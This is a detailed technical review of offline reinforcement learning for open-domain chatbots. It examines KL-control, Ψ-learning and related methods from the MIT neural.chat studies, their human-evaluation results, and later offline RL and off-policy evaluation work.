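Jaques and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the only available way to maximise user feedback over a whole conversation. Their discount factor of 0.5 makes it doubtful that their bots did this. In their notation, each token is one time step, so a reward's weight halves with every token of delay. A reward ten tokens away has a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

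How much this matters depends on which tokens in a reply receive the reward. In the 2020 paper's description of the method, software computes a reward after the reply is complete and the user has answered, but the description does not specify which tokens receive it. An early copy of the instructions for the released code, indexed as Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Chat*, does not explain how rewards are handled either.

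The table compares three possibilities for a bot whose replies are all eleven tokens long. It shows how much the user's reactions contribute to the Q-value of a reply's first word when each reaction earns a reward of 1.

| How the reward and discount apply | Reaction to this reply | Reaction to the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the last token only, discount per token | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
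| Same reward on every token, discount per token | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| One reward per reply, discount per reply | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If only the last token receives the reward, the first word gets almost no credit even for the reaction to its own reply. This would be a serious problem because the first word often determines the kind of reply. A signal of 0.001 would also be tiny compared with the overestimation of 0.2 in the "hey" example. The Batch Q bot began both of its printed replies with "where", a word that earns half of the question reward. This is easier to explain if the early tokens also received reward.

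If every token receives the reward, the bot can learn which replies users like, but it gets almost no incentive to choose an opening that improves the conversation later. The next reaction has more weight for the last few tokens of a reply, which are closer to it, but by then most of the reply has been chosen. The bot would plan ahead usefully only if the discount applied once per reply, and even then the reaction to the sixth reply would have a weight of about 0.03.

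Jaques and colleagues set the discount to 0.5 without giving a reason. A low discount limits how much overestimation builds up. Suppose that taking the maximum adds the same error b at every step. Each Q-value then includes the discounted error of the next one, and the total settles at γb/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. This total is b with a discount of 0.5 and 99b with 0.99, the value the group used for CartPole. Training the chatbot to look further ahead would therefore have added much larger errors to those that already made Batch Q incoherent. In their discussion, they leave rewards computed over many turns of conversation to future work.

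## Holding the chatbot to its pretrained model with a KL penalty

DBCQ used the language model only to propose words, and a Q-network with bad estimates selected among them. Jaques and colleagues' own method instead puts the language model into the training objective, where it lowers the value of every unlikely word. This technique, KL-control, comes from control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the same formula to networks that generate melodies and chemical structures.

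### The objective, word by word

Training under KL-control maximises

E[r]/c − KL(policy‖prior)

where E[r] is the average total reward for what the policy writes, and the second term is its divergence from the prior, added up over all the tokens. Multiplying everything by c does not change which policy comes out best, and the result is easier to read:

E[r] − c × KL(policy‖prior)

So c is the penalty strength, the reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. Moving two equally likely words to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.368 nats. At c = 2, that move improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.74.

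The equations in both papers divide the reward by c, so a larger c means a stronger penalty. But both papers list c among their settings as the "weight placed on RL reward vs. KL-divergence term", which suggests that a larger c means a weaker penalty. If the code multiplied the reward by c instead, then with c set to 2, each nat of KL divergence would offset 0.5 units of reward, rather than the 2 units the equations imply.

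The divergence is an average of ln π − ln p over the tokens the policy writes, so the objective splits into a sum with three terms for each token:

E[ Σ ( r/c + ln p(a|s) − ln π(a|s) ) ]

The r/c term is the reward, scaled down by the penalty strength.

The ln p term penalizes words that are unlikely under the prior. It is −0.7 for a word with a prior probability of 0.5 and −6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001. At c = 2, a policy that always chose the rarer word would need 13.8 units of reward to offset the penalty.

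The −ln π term rewards words the policy gives a low probability. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Without this term, the best policy would always write the word with the highest r/c + ln p. Jaques and colleagues included it because dialogue models tend to end up repeating a few dull replies. When the policy matches the prior, the two logarithms cancel and there is no penalty.

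This objective has no discount, but the group trained with γ = 0.5, and the training formula discounts future penalties as well as future rewards. The penalty for a word that is unlikely under the pretrained model therefore counts in full when the bot chooses that word, but only one-eighth as much when the bot chooses a word that will force the unlikely one three tokens later.

### The best policy for a single choice

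With only one word left to write, the best policy has an exact formula. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(a) × ( r(a)/c + ln p(a) − ln π(a) )

Give each word a weight w(a) = p(a) × exp(r(a)/c), and call the sum of all the weights Z. The logarithm of w(a) is r(a)/c + ln p(a), the first two terms in the bracket, so the whole expression equals

ln Z − Σ π(a) × ( ln π(a) − ln(w(a)/Z) )

The sum on the right is the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution w/Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore w/Z itself:

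π*(a) = p(a) × exp(r(a)/c) / Z

The best policy multiplies each of the prior's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Every c units of extra reward multiply a word's odds against another word by about 2.7. A word with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward.

Suppose the bot has written "i am so" and can continue with "tired", "happy" or "banana". The prior gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Their estimated rewards are 0, 1 and 6, but the 6 is an extrapolation error, since nobody in the log reacted to "banana". The table shows the best policy at different penalty strengths.

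| Penalty strength c | "tired" | "happy" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, for comparison | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 51.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 28.7% | 51.9% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 97.9% |

Ordinary Q-learning would write "banana" every time. With the KL penalty at c = 2, the bot mostly avoids "banana" and still learns to say "happy" more often. At c = 0.5, the penalty is too weak to stop the error, and at c = 10, it is so strong that the bot learns almost nothing from the reward.

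A 1.6 per cent chance of a nonsense word at each of eleven tokens would put at least one in about 16 per cent of the bot's replies. This is one reason to keep the five-pass minimum alongside the penalty. If taking the lowest of five estimates brought the value of "banana" down from 6 to 2, its probability at c = 2 would fall to 0.2 per cent.

The KL penalty does little to slow the rise of "happy", because the pretrained model already gave it a high probability. This is desirable when "happy" is a good reply, but the penalty is just as weak when the reward favours "happy" for a poor reason.

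A value of c is also hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving c. In the 2020 paper, for example, the weight of 0.10 reduces the maximum question reward from 1 to 0.1. Dividing that by 2 gives 0.05, which would raise the odds of asking a question by only 5 per cent. Such a small increase could hardly have changed how the bots talked. The software may have rescaled the rewards first, or credit may have built up over several tokens. Errors in the value estimates may also have caused much of the change.

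### KL-control Q and Ψ-learning

For longer replies, the bot has to learn how much each word is worth, including what follows it, and the group tried two ways of doing this. *KL-control Q* adds the two logarithms to the reward and otherwise keeps the ordinary Bellman update, including its maximum over possible next words. *Ψ-learning* (psi-learning) replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

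target = r/c + ln p(a|s) + γ × ln Σ exp(Ψ(s′, a′))

Here Ψ(s, a) serves as the Q-value, and the policy chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp(Ψ(s, a)). The −ln π term doesn't appear separately because the log-sum-exp already includes it. In the one-word case, ln Z was the highest total any policy could reach with the entropy bonus included, and the log-sum-exp is the same quantity for the next word.

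Jaques and colleagues expect Ψ-learning to overestimate less, an argument they take from earlier research. The overestimate depends on how far noise moves the result. A log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum of the same numbers, but the log-sum-exp of the true values is higher too, so that difference alone is not overestimation.

In the earlier "hey" example, the four estimates were 0.7, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9, and their maximum was 0.4 above the true value of 1. Their log-sum-exp is 2.42, compared with 2.39 for four true values of 1, so the error is 0.03. After discounting, the error passed back to "hey" is about 0.02 instead of 0.2.

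The maximum includes the full error of the word with the highest estimate. The log-sum-exp depends on all four words, so estimates that are too low offset much of the error from those that are too high. The errors offset each other best when they are small. If all four were ten times as large, the maximum would be 4 too high. The log-sum-exp would be 2.6 too high, because a single estimate would dominate the sum. Dividing rewards by a larger c shrinks the errors along with the rewards, so the errors offset each other better.

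KL-control Q also has some protection, because its maximum includes the ln p term. In the "banana" example at c = 2, r/c + ln p is −0.5 for "tired", −0.4 for "happy" and −3.9 for "banana", so even a hard maximum picks "happy". At c = 0.5, it is 5.1 for "banana" and 1.1 for "happy", so the maximum picks "banana" and passes on the error.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes how both variants connect one reply to the next. When the bot reaches the last token of a reply, the software adds the user's answer to the conversation and takes the target network's estimates for the first token of the bot's next reply. Rewards for later replies can therefore affect the estimated value of earlier ones, though the low discount keeps this effect small.

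### The training recipe

The full Way Off-Policy method combines the KL penalty, Ψ-learning and the five-pass minimum. For the 2020 paper, the group started from the prior's weights, set c to 2 and trained on batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.0001. To limit the effect of a few extreme targets, they capped the size of each update and used a loss that grows with the square of small errors but linearly with large ones.

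Jaques and colleagues report 2,000 epochs of training in about half an hour. An epoch normally means one pass through all the data, which here would be about 1,400 batches. Completing 2,000 such epochs in that time would require over 1,500 updates a second, far too many for this model on a gaming graphics card. Their "epoch" was more likely a single batch. In that case, the bots saw about 64,000 exchanges, or about 1.4 passes through the log. The preprint reports training for 800 to 1,000 batches, about two passes through its smaller log.

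Short training also limits how far a policy can move. The researchers chose when to stop training by chatting with the bots, which is also how they chose the reward weights. They kept the KL-control Q bot from epoch 1,600 and the Ψ-learning bot from epoch 1,800. The distance between the finished bots and the prior therefore depended on the researchers' impressions and on the constant c, and the appendix describes no trial of other values of c.

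The preprint also tries a different prior. Because many chatbots had produced the log, the group averaged the predictions of several models:

p(a|s) = Σ S(M) × p(a|s; M)

S(M) is the share given to model M, based for example on its quality or on how much of the log it wrote. Averaging limits the penalty on words that only some of the models make likely. If ten models have equal shares and only one of them gives a word a probability of 0.5, the average is at least 0.05. The penalty for using that word is then at most 2.3 nats higher than it would be with that model alone as the prior.

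The averaged prior made no clear difference to people's ratings. The average quality rating was 2.60 out of 7 with it and 2.33 without it, but the total over all five scales was 14.44 with it and 14.67 without it, and the margins of error overlap widely. The 2020 paper does not include this variant in its results.

### Divergence curves and two balancing tasks

Both papers plot each policy's divergence from the prior during training. Batch Q kept moving away from the prior, while the policies trained with the penalty stayed closer to it throughout. These curves confirm that the penalty limited divergence, but they don't measure whether a bot improved, since a bot that learned nothing would have a divergence of zero.

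The tests on standard control exercises are more informative because there the reward is the actual goal. Besides CartPole, Jaques and colleagues used Acrobot, in which a program swings a two-part pendulum upward by turning the joint in the middle. The online program that produced the records trained for 20,000 steps, and the offline methods received one of four kinds of log:

- *Full buffer*: all 20,000 steps, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play.
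- *Concurrent*: a moving window of the latest 1,000 steps, in the order in which the online program experienced them.
- *Expert demonstrator*: 10,000 steps from the fully trained program.
- *Noisy demonstrator*: steps from a program that acted at random 30 per cent of the time.

In the appendix's experiments, Way Off-Policy outperformed Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and the program that had produced the log, across 50 runs of each method. On CartPole, this held for all four kinds of log. With expert logs, where Batch Q failed, the penalty kept the new program close to actions in the log. With noisy logs, plain imitation copied the random actions, while training on the reward led Way Off-Policy to drop them.

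These tests used a different penalty from the chatbots, however. Jaques and colleagues gave the two logarithms separate weights, 0.5 for ln p and 0.1 for ln π. With unequal weights, the two terms no longer add up to a KL divergence. For a single choice, maximising r + 0.5 ln p − 0.1 ln π gives a policy proportional to

p(a)⁵ × exp(10 × r(a))

Raising the prior to the fifth power exaggerates its preferences. Suppose a noisy CartPole program picks the better of two actions 85 per cent of the time, and the rewards do not separate the two. A policy proportional to p⁵ would pick the better action 99.98 per cent of the time, while a true KL penalty would leave the figure at 85 per cent. Some of the advantage on noisy logs could therefore come from sharpening the prior.

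For the control tasks, the group also used a different prior, a small network trained on the log itself, so staying near the prior meant staying near the data. The chatbots' prior was trained on Reddit conversations, and it could give high probability to a sensible reply that no bot in the log had tried. For the chatbots, the penalty therefore does more to keep the English fluent than to keep the value estimates accurate. CartPole also has only two actions, so good results there are weak evidence about how the method performs with a vocabulary of 20,000.

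### KL-control among other offline methods

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides remedies for extrapolation error into two groups. *Policy constraints* keep the new policy near the one that produced the data. *Uncertainty-based methods* estimate how reliable each Q-value is and rely less on the unreliable ones. Way Off-Policy uses both kinds, with the KL penalty as the policy constraint and the five-pass minimum as the uncertainty-based method.

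Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that a KL constraint is too strict. To avoid extrapolation error, a policy only has to stay within the *support* of the data, meaning the actions that the earlier policy took with reasonable probability. It does not have to take them as often as the earlier policy did. If the earlier policy acted almost at random, a policy held close to it will also act almost at random, even when the log contains enough information to do much better.

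In the "banana" example, a support constraint with a cut-off of 0.01 excludes "banana" whatever its estimated reward and lets the policy output "happy" every time. Under KL-control at c = 2, the policy still outputs "tired" 47 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also notes that the best policy may put all its probability on one action, and that a KL constraint can prevent this. That is a clear drawback for a robot with one right move, but less clearly one for a chatbot, because a chatbot that always writes the highest-valued word gives the same reply whenever the same conversation comes up.

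Kumar and colleagues tested their method, BEAR, on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. BEAR keeps the policy near the data using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead of KL divergence. MMD compares samples from two distributions and, when the samples are few, works roughly as a support constraint. One of their baselines was KL-control, for which they cite the chatbot preprint. When trained on a million steps from a half-trained robot, KL-control usually did about as well as plain imitation or worse. On data from random and near-optimal robots, it could be unstable.

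A few months later, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a result more favorable to KL-control. They built a framework, BRAC, in which BEAR and KL-control are special cases, and compared its parts one at a time on the same kind of simulated robots. They tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths for every combination. With that tuning, KL divergence, MMD and a third measure, Wasserstein distance, performed about equally well. Wu and colleagues add that reusing the best MMD settings for KL divergence would have made KL look worse than it was.

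Tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Kumar and colleagues also put a KL constraint into BEAR and tuned it by hand, but on data from half-trained robots it still did worse than MMD. Wu and colleagues' logs came mostly from half-trained robots with some added noise, and at most about a third of the steps in any log were fully random. None came from an almost random robot, where a KL penalty should do the most harm. Wu and colleagues expect the choice between the two kinds of constraint to matter more in other settings, such as those with fewer possible states.

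Three of their other findings are relevant to the chatbots. A penalty inside the value estimates, as in KL-control, did slightly better than one applied only when updating the policy. Taking the lower of two Q-networks' estimates helped, and a single network sometimes failed, which supports the idea behind taking the minimum of five passes. The KL penalty also clearly beat the original BCQ on every task. The original includes the perturbation model that DBCQ lacks, so its absence probably does not fully explain why DBCQ lost to KL-control in the chatbot study.

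In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the penalty strength. Wu and colleagues picked the best settings by running the trained robots in the simulator, which a developer with only a log cannot do. They also checked whether the learned Q-values could guide the choice, but these predicted actual performance poorly. To choose settings by the simulator method, a chatbot developer would have to test the trained chatbots in conversations with people.

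A penalty on the policy does not guarantee sound value estimates. *BRAC+* (2021) argues mathematically that, under mild assumptions, Q-values can still grow without limit in methods of this kind. It adds a penalty on the Q-network, and the improved method beat earlier ones of the same family by 40 to 87 per cent on standard benchmarks. The chatbots' low discount factor would have limited this growth.

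The survey lists several other methods that reach a similar policy without estimating the value of untried actions. They start from the closed-form optimum, which is the prior times an exponential of the estimated value, and train a network to imitate it by giving more weight to the better actions in the log. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed a closely related method for conversations, reward-weighted fine-tuning.

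Later work on dialogue used larger models. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) built their method, ILQL, on GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model. They object that KL-control has to look up the prior's probabilities throughout training, which complicates the system and adds another source of error. They also describe earlier methods of its type as slow to train and sensitive to their settings.

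ILQL avoids the maximum over untried words by training a second estimate, V, only on logged words. The training loss gives more weight to errors where the logged Q-value is above V than to errors where it is below. If the Q-values 0 and 1 occur equally often and those above V get nine times the weight, V settles at 0.9, close to the best logged value. The Bellman update then uses V in place of the maximum.

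To write a reply, ILQL combines these values with a language model fine-tuned on the log:

π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) × exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

V(s) is the same for every word, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the closed-form policy of KL-control, with β in place of 1/c. The value estimates differ because ILQL's do not include a penalty for future words. ILQL applies β only during text generation, so a developer can change it without retraining. In the chatbot study, each new value of c would have needed another training run and another round of test conversations.

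Snell and colleagues still ran into the "banana" problem. Their fine-tuned model gave small but nonzero probabilities to extremely unlikely words, and some of these words had badly wrong Q-values. Cutting off the least likely words often worked, but they preferred adding a training term that lowers the Q-values of words the log does not contain, because it needed less tuning.

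## Testing the trained chatbots on new users

The MIT group put its finished bots back on neural.chat and paid new people to talk to them, because divergence curves and pole-balancing exercises don't measure whether people enjoy talking to a bot. The new users rated the bots trained with the KL penalty above those trained by other offline methods, but rated the original language model even higher.

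### How the two studies worked

The group recruited workers through Mechanical Turk for both papers. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, 90 workers gave 718 ratings, each after at least three turns of conversation. In the 2020 paper, 80 workers gave 600 ratings, each after at least six turns. Workers could type whatever they liked, and after each chat they rated the bot on the site's five seven-point scales, so the total runs from 5 to 35.

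The researchers calculated two more measures from the chats. "Votes" combines a bot's upvotes and downvotes, and "human reward" combines users' reactions to it, such as laughter. Both are z-scores, so zero is the average.

The table gives the 2020 results from Jaques and colleagues, with 40 ratings per bot. The prior here is plain VHRED, before any reinforcement learning.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total (95% interval) | Votes | Human reward |
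|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 1.98 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 1.80 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q with five-pass minimum | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
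| Batch Q | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

None of these bots was good. Even the prior averaged only 3.2 per scale, below the midpoint of 4. It scored 3.85 points higher in total than KL-control Q, the best of the trained bots in the table. Judging by the printed intervals, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

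The KL penalty was supposed to keep the language plausible, so it is surprising that the two KL-control bots scored about the same for fluency (2.88 and 2.73) as Batch Q (2.85), which produced lines like "where did you say to me?". Workers may have judged fluency phrase by phrase, and many of Batch Q's phrases are fine on their own. Most of the KL-control bots' advantage over Batch Q came from diversity, quality and relatedness. In the 2019 study, the KL-control bots scored higher for fluency, at 3.24 and 3.73 compared with 2.36 for Batch Q.

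### Happier reactions, lower ratings

Human reward gave the opposite result from the ratings. Jaques and colleagues report that both KL-control bots drew more positive sentiment and more laughter from users than the prior did. Even the barely coherent Batch Q bot had a slightly higher human reward than the prior. Across the six bots in the table, the correlation between human reward and total rating is only about 0.16.

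The votes users cast by clicking a button on a reply broadly agreed with the total ratings that workers gave at the end. The correlation is about 0.96, though six bots are too few for a precise figure. Both measures rank the bots in almost the same order, with only the two Batch Q bots swapped. Users' laughter and cheerful wording did not agree with either measure.

The rise in human reward is less certain than the fall in ratings, because the paper's table has no intervals for human reward. The gap between the prior and the Ψ-learning bot is 0.29 standard deviations. The margin of error on that gap would be about 0.44 if each of the 40 conversations contributed one score, or nearer 0.18 if each of the six replies per conversation counted separately. In the 2019 study, the difference was in the same direction but much smaller. The prior scored −0.05, and the two KL-control bots scored 0.01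 and 0.03.

### How secure the lead over other offline methods is

Jaques and colleagues compared the methods with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which computes a ratio, F. F is large when the groups' averages differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. The researchers report F = 7.328 and p < .005, and conclude that the KL-control bots are significantly better than Batch Q and DBCQ.

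The paper does not give the degrees of freedom, which would show how it grouped the bots. Treating the bots as three families (KL-control, Batch Q and DBCQ) and working back from the printed intervals gives an F of about 7.4, so the paper probably used this grouping. If so, a large F means that at least one family differs from the others, but it does not show which one.

The two KL-control bots together beat the two Batch Q bots by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4. Their lead over DBCQ was 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of 1.7, so the 2020 totals alone don't establish that KL-control is better.

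However, DBCQ owes much of its total to diversity. It scored 3.22 on that scale, more than either KL-control bot, because its nearly random text is varied. Without the diversity scale, DBCQ has 6.95 points and the KL-control bots have 9.54 and 9.01. The 2019 study also found a wider gap in the full totals, 13.98 and 14.67 for KL-control and 10.58 for DBCQ.

A one-way ANOVA also treats every rating as if it came from a different person, but each worker in 2020 rated seven or eight bots. A generous worker raises the scores of all the bots they rate. Including a separate term for each worker would remove that effect and might well have strengthened the result, since differences between workers add scatter unrelated to the bots. But no worker rated all the bots, so some bots may also have had more generous raters than others.

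The researchers picked the stopping points by hand and knew which bots used their own methods, so their choices could also have favoured those methods. In the comparison with the prior, this selection could only help the trained bots, so their worse results are more convincing.

### A second experiment that was not new

The appendix to the 2020 paper presents the same comparison with VHRED-EI as the starting model. Jaques and colleagues describe it as a replication with the same findings. But its mean ratings match those in the 2019 preprint row by row, for both the training methods and the single rewards.

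The two documents even share an arithmetic error. Both give Batch Q's total as 11.91, but its five scores add up to 10.92. The error matters a little because Batch Q with the five-pass minimum scored 11.07. With the correct total, the minimum appears to improve the bot's score by 0.15 points rather than lower it by 0.84.

The appendix adds only one new row, the rating of 18.59 for VHRED-EI itself, so it doesn't count as a third study alongside those from 2019 and 2020. In both studies, KL-control did better than the other offline methods, and no trained bot had a higher total than its prior.

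### Why the trained bots fell below the prior

Jaques and colleagues point to the trained bots' greater repetition, both within a reply and over a conversation. The largest gap between the prior and the KL-control bots is in diversity. The researchers suspect that the log was too small, which led the bots to settle on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in it.

The ratings don't support the idea that a lack of data was the main problem. The 2020 log was about three times as large as the 2019 one, but the bot trained with the full Way Off-Policy method was rated 4.7 points below its prior in 2020, compared with 3.9 points below in 2019. This is not a clean test, because the rewards, the starting model and the minimum length of the chats had also changed.

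In 2020, 30 per cent of the reward weight went to avoiding repetition, yet the bots repeated themselves more than a model that had never received such a reward. They may have failed to learn from that part of the reward, or other parts may have outweighed it. Lower diversity ratings account for only about 37 per cent of the gap in total rating. The KL-control bots also scored lower on the other four scales, including about a point lower on fluency.

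The researchers' other explanation is that their eight reward signals probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. The human reward column supports this, because the KL-control bots earned more of the reactions they were trained to elicit, yet people still liked them less.

Jaques and colleagues also argue that a lower rating can be acceptable, because a company may need its bot to be polite and positive even if some users find it duller. That is a reasonable defence of using the method to control a bot's manner, but the group had set out to produce better conversations.

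### Training on one reward at a time

The group also used the full Way Off-Policy method to train bots on one reward each. The table compares their total ratings with those of the combined-reward bot and the prior. A dash means the group did not report a bot for that reward.

| Reward | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | – | 15.48 |
| Word overlap, user and bot | – | 14.60 |
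| Manual votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Questions from the bot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Similar meaning, user and bot | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Bot sentiment | – | 12.05 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 | – |
| Sentiment transition | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Combined reward | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Prior | 18.59 | 16.03 |

Most of these totals have a margin of error between 1.5 and 2 points, so the order in the middle of each column means little. Similar meaning came last in 2019 and second to last in 2020. User sentiment came first in 2019 and fourth in 2020.

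Only the low-repetition bot came close to its prior. The difference of 0.55 points is well within the margin of error, and the bot scored higher than the prior on relatedness (2.63 against 2.43) and empathy (3.65 against 3.08). It scored lower on diversity (2.95 against 4.05), which its reward was meant to protect, so counting repeated words evidently misses much of what people mean by variety.

In the 2020 study, every single-reward bot scored above the Ψ-learning bot trained on the combined reward. This counts against the idea that combining rewards is safer because they are harder to exploit together. In the 2019 study, however, the combined-reward bot did better than six of the eight single-reward bots. The papers don't explain why the results conflict.

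Jaques and colleagues also write that implicit signals outperformed manual votes, and that maximising user sentiment gave the highest quality. On the quality scale, the sentiment bot scored 2.60 and the vote bot 2.53, each plus or minus about 0.5. The vote bot had a higher total score than the sentiment and laughter bots. Only the bots trained for low repetition and word overlap had higher totals, and neither of these signals is a reaction from the user.

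The 2019 ratings support the claim more strongly, at least for sentiment, which beat votes by 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 2.2. But sentiment was the best of seven rewards compared with votes, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Laughter did no better than votes. Together, the studies suggest that sentiment may be a better training signal than votes, but they provide no evidence that laughter is.

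The vote bot's respectable score is hard to interpret because votes were scarce. Under a KL penalty, a bot with almost nothing to learn from stays close to the prior, which people liked best. The vote bot may therefore have scored well because training changed it less. The same could be true of any other bot that did well. The researchers could check this by comparing each bot's divergence from the prior with its rating, but the papers give no divergence figures for the single-reward bots.

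### Practising on a copy instead of a log

Members of the same group also tried similar rewards without a log. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, the bot trains by talking to a frozen copy of itself. Each conversation starts with a random sentence from the training data and continues for three turns per side, because longer ones tended to go off topic. Software then rewards the bot for positive sentiment, questions, low repetition and similarity to the other side's message, and penalises toxic language. Half of the combined weight goes to low repetition and a quarter to questions.

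As in online learning, the bot can try a new reply and get a score for it at once. Training uses REINFORCE, which doesn't use Q-values. It adds up the discounted rewards that followed a reply to get R, then minimises −R × ln π(a|s). This makes replies more likely if rewards followed them and less likely if penalties did.

The new method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (VHRL), also applies the reward to the random vector z that VHRED draws before it writes each reply:

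loss = −(α × R × ln p(z|s) + β × R × ln π(a|z, s))

Here a is the whole reply, and α and β set how strongly the reward affects the two choices. The bot draws z once per reply but chooses a token perhaps eleven times. A reward for a property of the whole reply, such as not repeating an earlier reply, is therefore easier to assign. The loss contains no penalty for departing from the prior.

Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for two studies, one testing single rewards and one testing training methods. The workers met the bots in random order, chatted with each for at least three turns and rated them on the same scales as before, except empathy. Totals therefore run from 4 to 28 and can't be compared directly with those above. The table shows the bots trained on all five rewards and two trained without reinforcement learning (VHRED and a Transformer of comparable size).

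| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Total | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.26 | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| VHRED | 2.84 | 4.43 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| REINFORCE on words only | 2.89 | 3.67 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer | 2.62 | 3.23 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| VHRL with separately trained levels | 2.46 | 3.61 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Offline Ψ-learning from the log | 2.17 | 3.13 | 11.17 | 11.44 |

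VHRL is the only trained bot that scored above VHRED, and Saleh and colleagues present this as an improvement in human judgements. It led by 0.22 points out of 28, and they give no margin of error. The totals in the other two studies had margins of error well over a point, so VHRL and VHRED are better regarded as tied. The offline bot did much worse, finishing last at 3.1 points below VHRED.

VHRED used a swear word in 1.5 per cent of its replies to 10,000 test messages, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds. Rewards of this kind can evidently change a bot's language without greatly lowering its ratings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the log, though, because the offline bot also used a different learning algorithm.

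In the study of single rewards, people talked longest to the bot they rated worst. That bot, trained with REINFORCE on the question reward, asked the same question over and over. Its ratings summed to 11.23, the lowest of the ten bots, and its conversations had the highest average length, 12.98. VHRL trained on the same reward had the highest sum, 15.48, and shorter conversations. These sums were calculated from the separate scales because the printed totals don't match the columns. The results suggest that longer conversations may not be a reliable sign of engagement, although Saleh and colleagues treat VHRL's longer chats in the main table as one.

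### Screening a bot before anyone talks to it

All of these tests exposed paid workers to bots that might have been incoherent or worse. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates from an existing log how a new bot would score, before any user meets it. The simplest version gives each logged reply a weight

w = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the new bot's probability of giving that reply and b(a|s) is the old bot's. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged rewards, Σwr / Σw.

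Suppose an old bot joked in 20 of 100 logged replies. The jokes earned an average reward of 0.8 and the other replies 0.5. A new bot would joke 60 per cent of the time, so each logged joke gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each other reply gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The new bot's estimated average reward is (20 × 3 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the old bot.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this to a health coach built on a large language model. Seven students talked to it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 turns. The researchers evaluated only two decisions, whether to use a tool such as web search and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and did not change the language model. They compared four rules for making these decisions, without running any of them on users.

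Always using a tool had the best overall estimate, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, so a developer who looked only at the average would have released the coach with that rule. But among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool cut estimated satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations.

Both results are fragile. The interval for the best rule runs from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlaps all the others. The ranking also depends on how the researchers weighted the parts of the reward. Always using a tool did slightly worse than never using one on unweighted tool outcomes and engagement, and also on estimated satisfaction. With seven students divided into four types, at least one type has no more than one student. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and that they had to reconstruct the old policy's probabilities because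 the system had not recorded them.

Applying the method to the neural.chat bots would be much harder. The health coach had four tool options and two styles, so the log could contain examples of every combination. With whole replies, the weights quickly become extreme. If a new bot makes each of eleven tokens twice as likely as the old one did, the reply gets a weight of 2¹¹ = 2,048, and a handful of such replies would determine the result. Ozolcer and Bae capped their weights at 50. They also evaluated one turn at a time, which would miss users' growing boredom when a bot keeps repeating itself.

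*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) presents ENIGMA, a method for evaluating chatbots over whole conversations. It directly estimates how much more often the new bot would reach a given point in a conversation than the old bots did in the log. Developers don't need to know how likely the old bots were to give each reply, which would be convenient for a log from more than 40 chatbots. A pretrained language model helps the method generalise from logged replies to similar ones.

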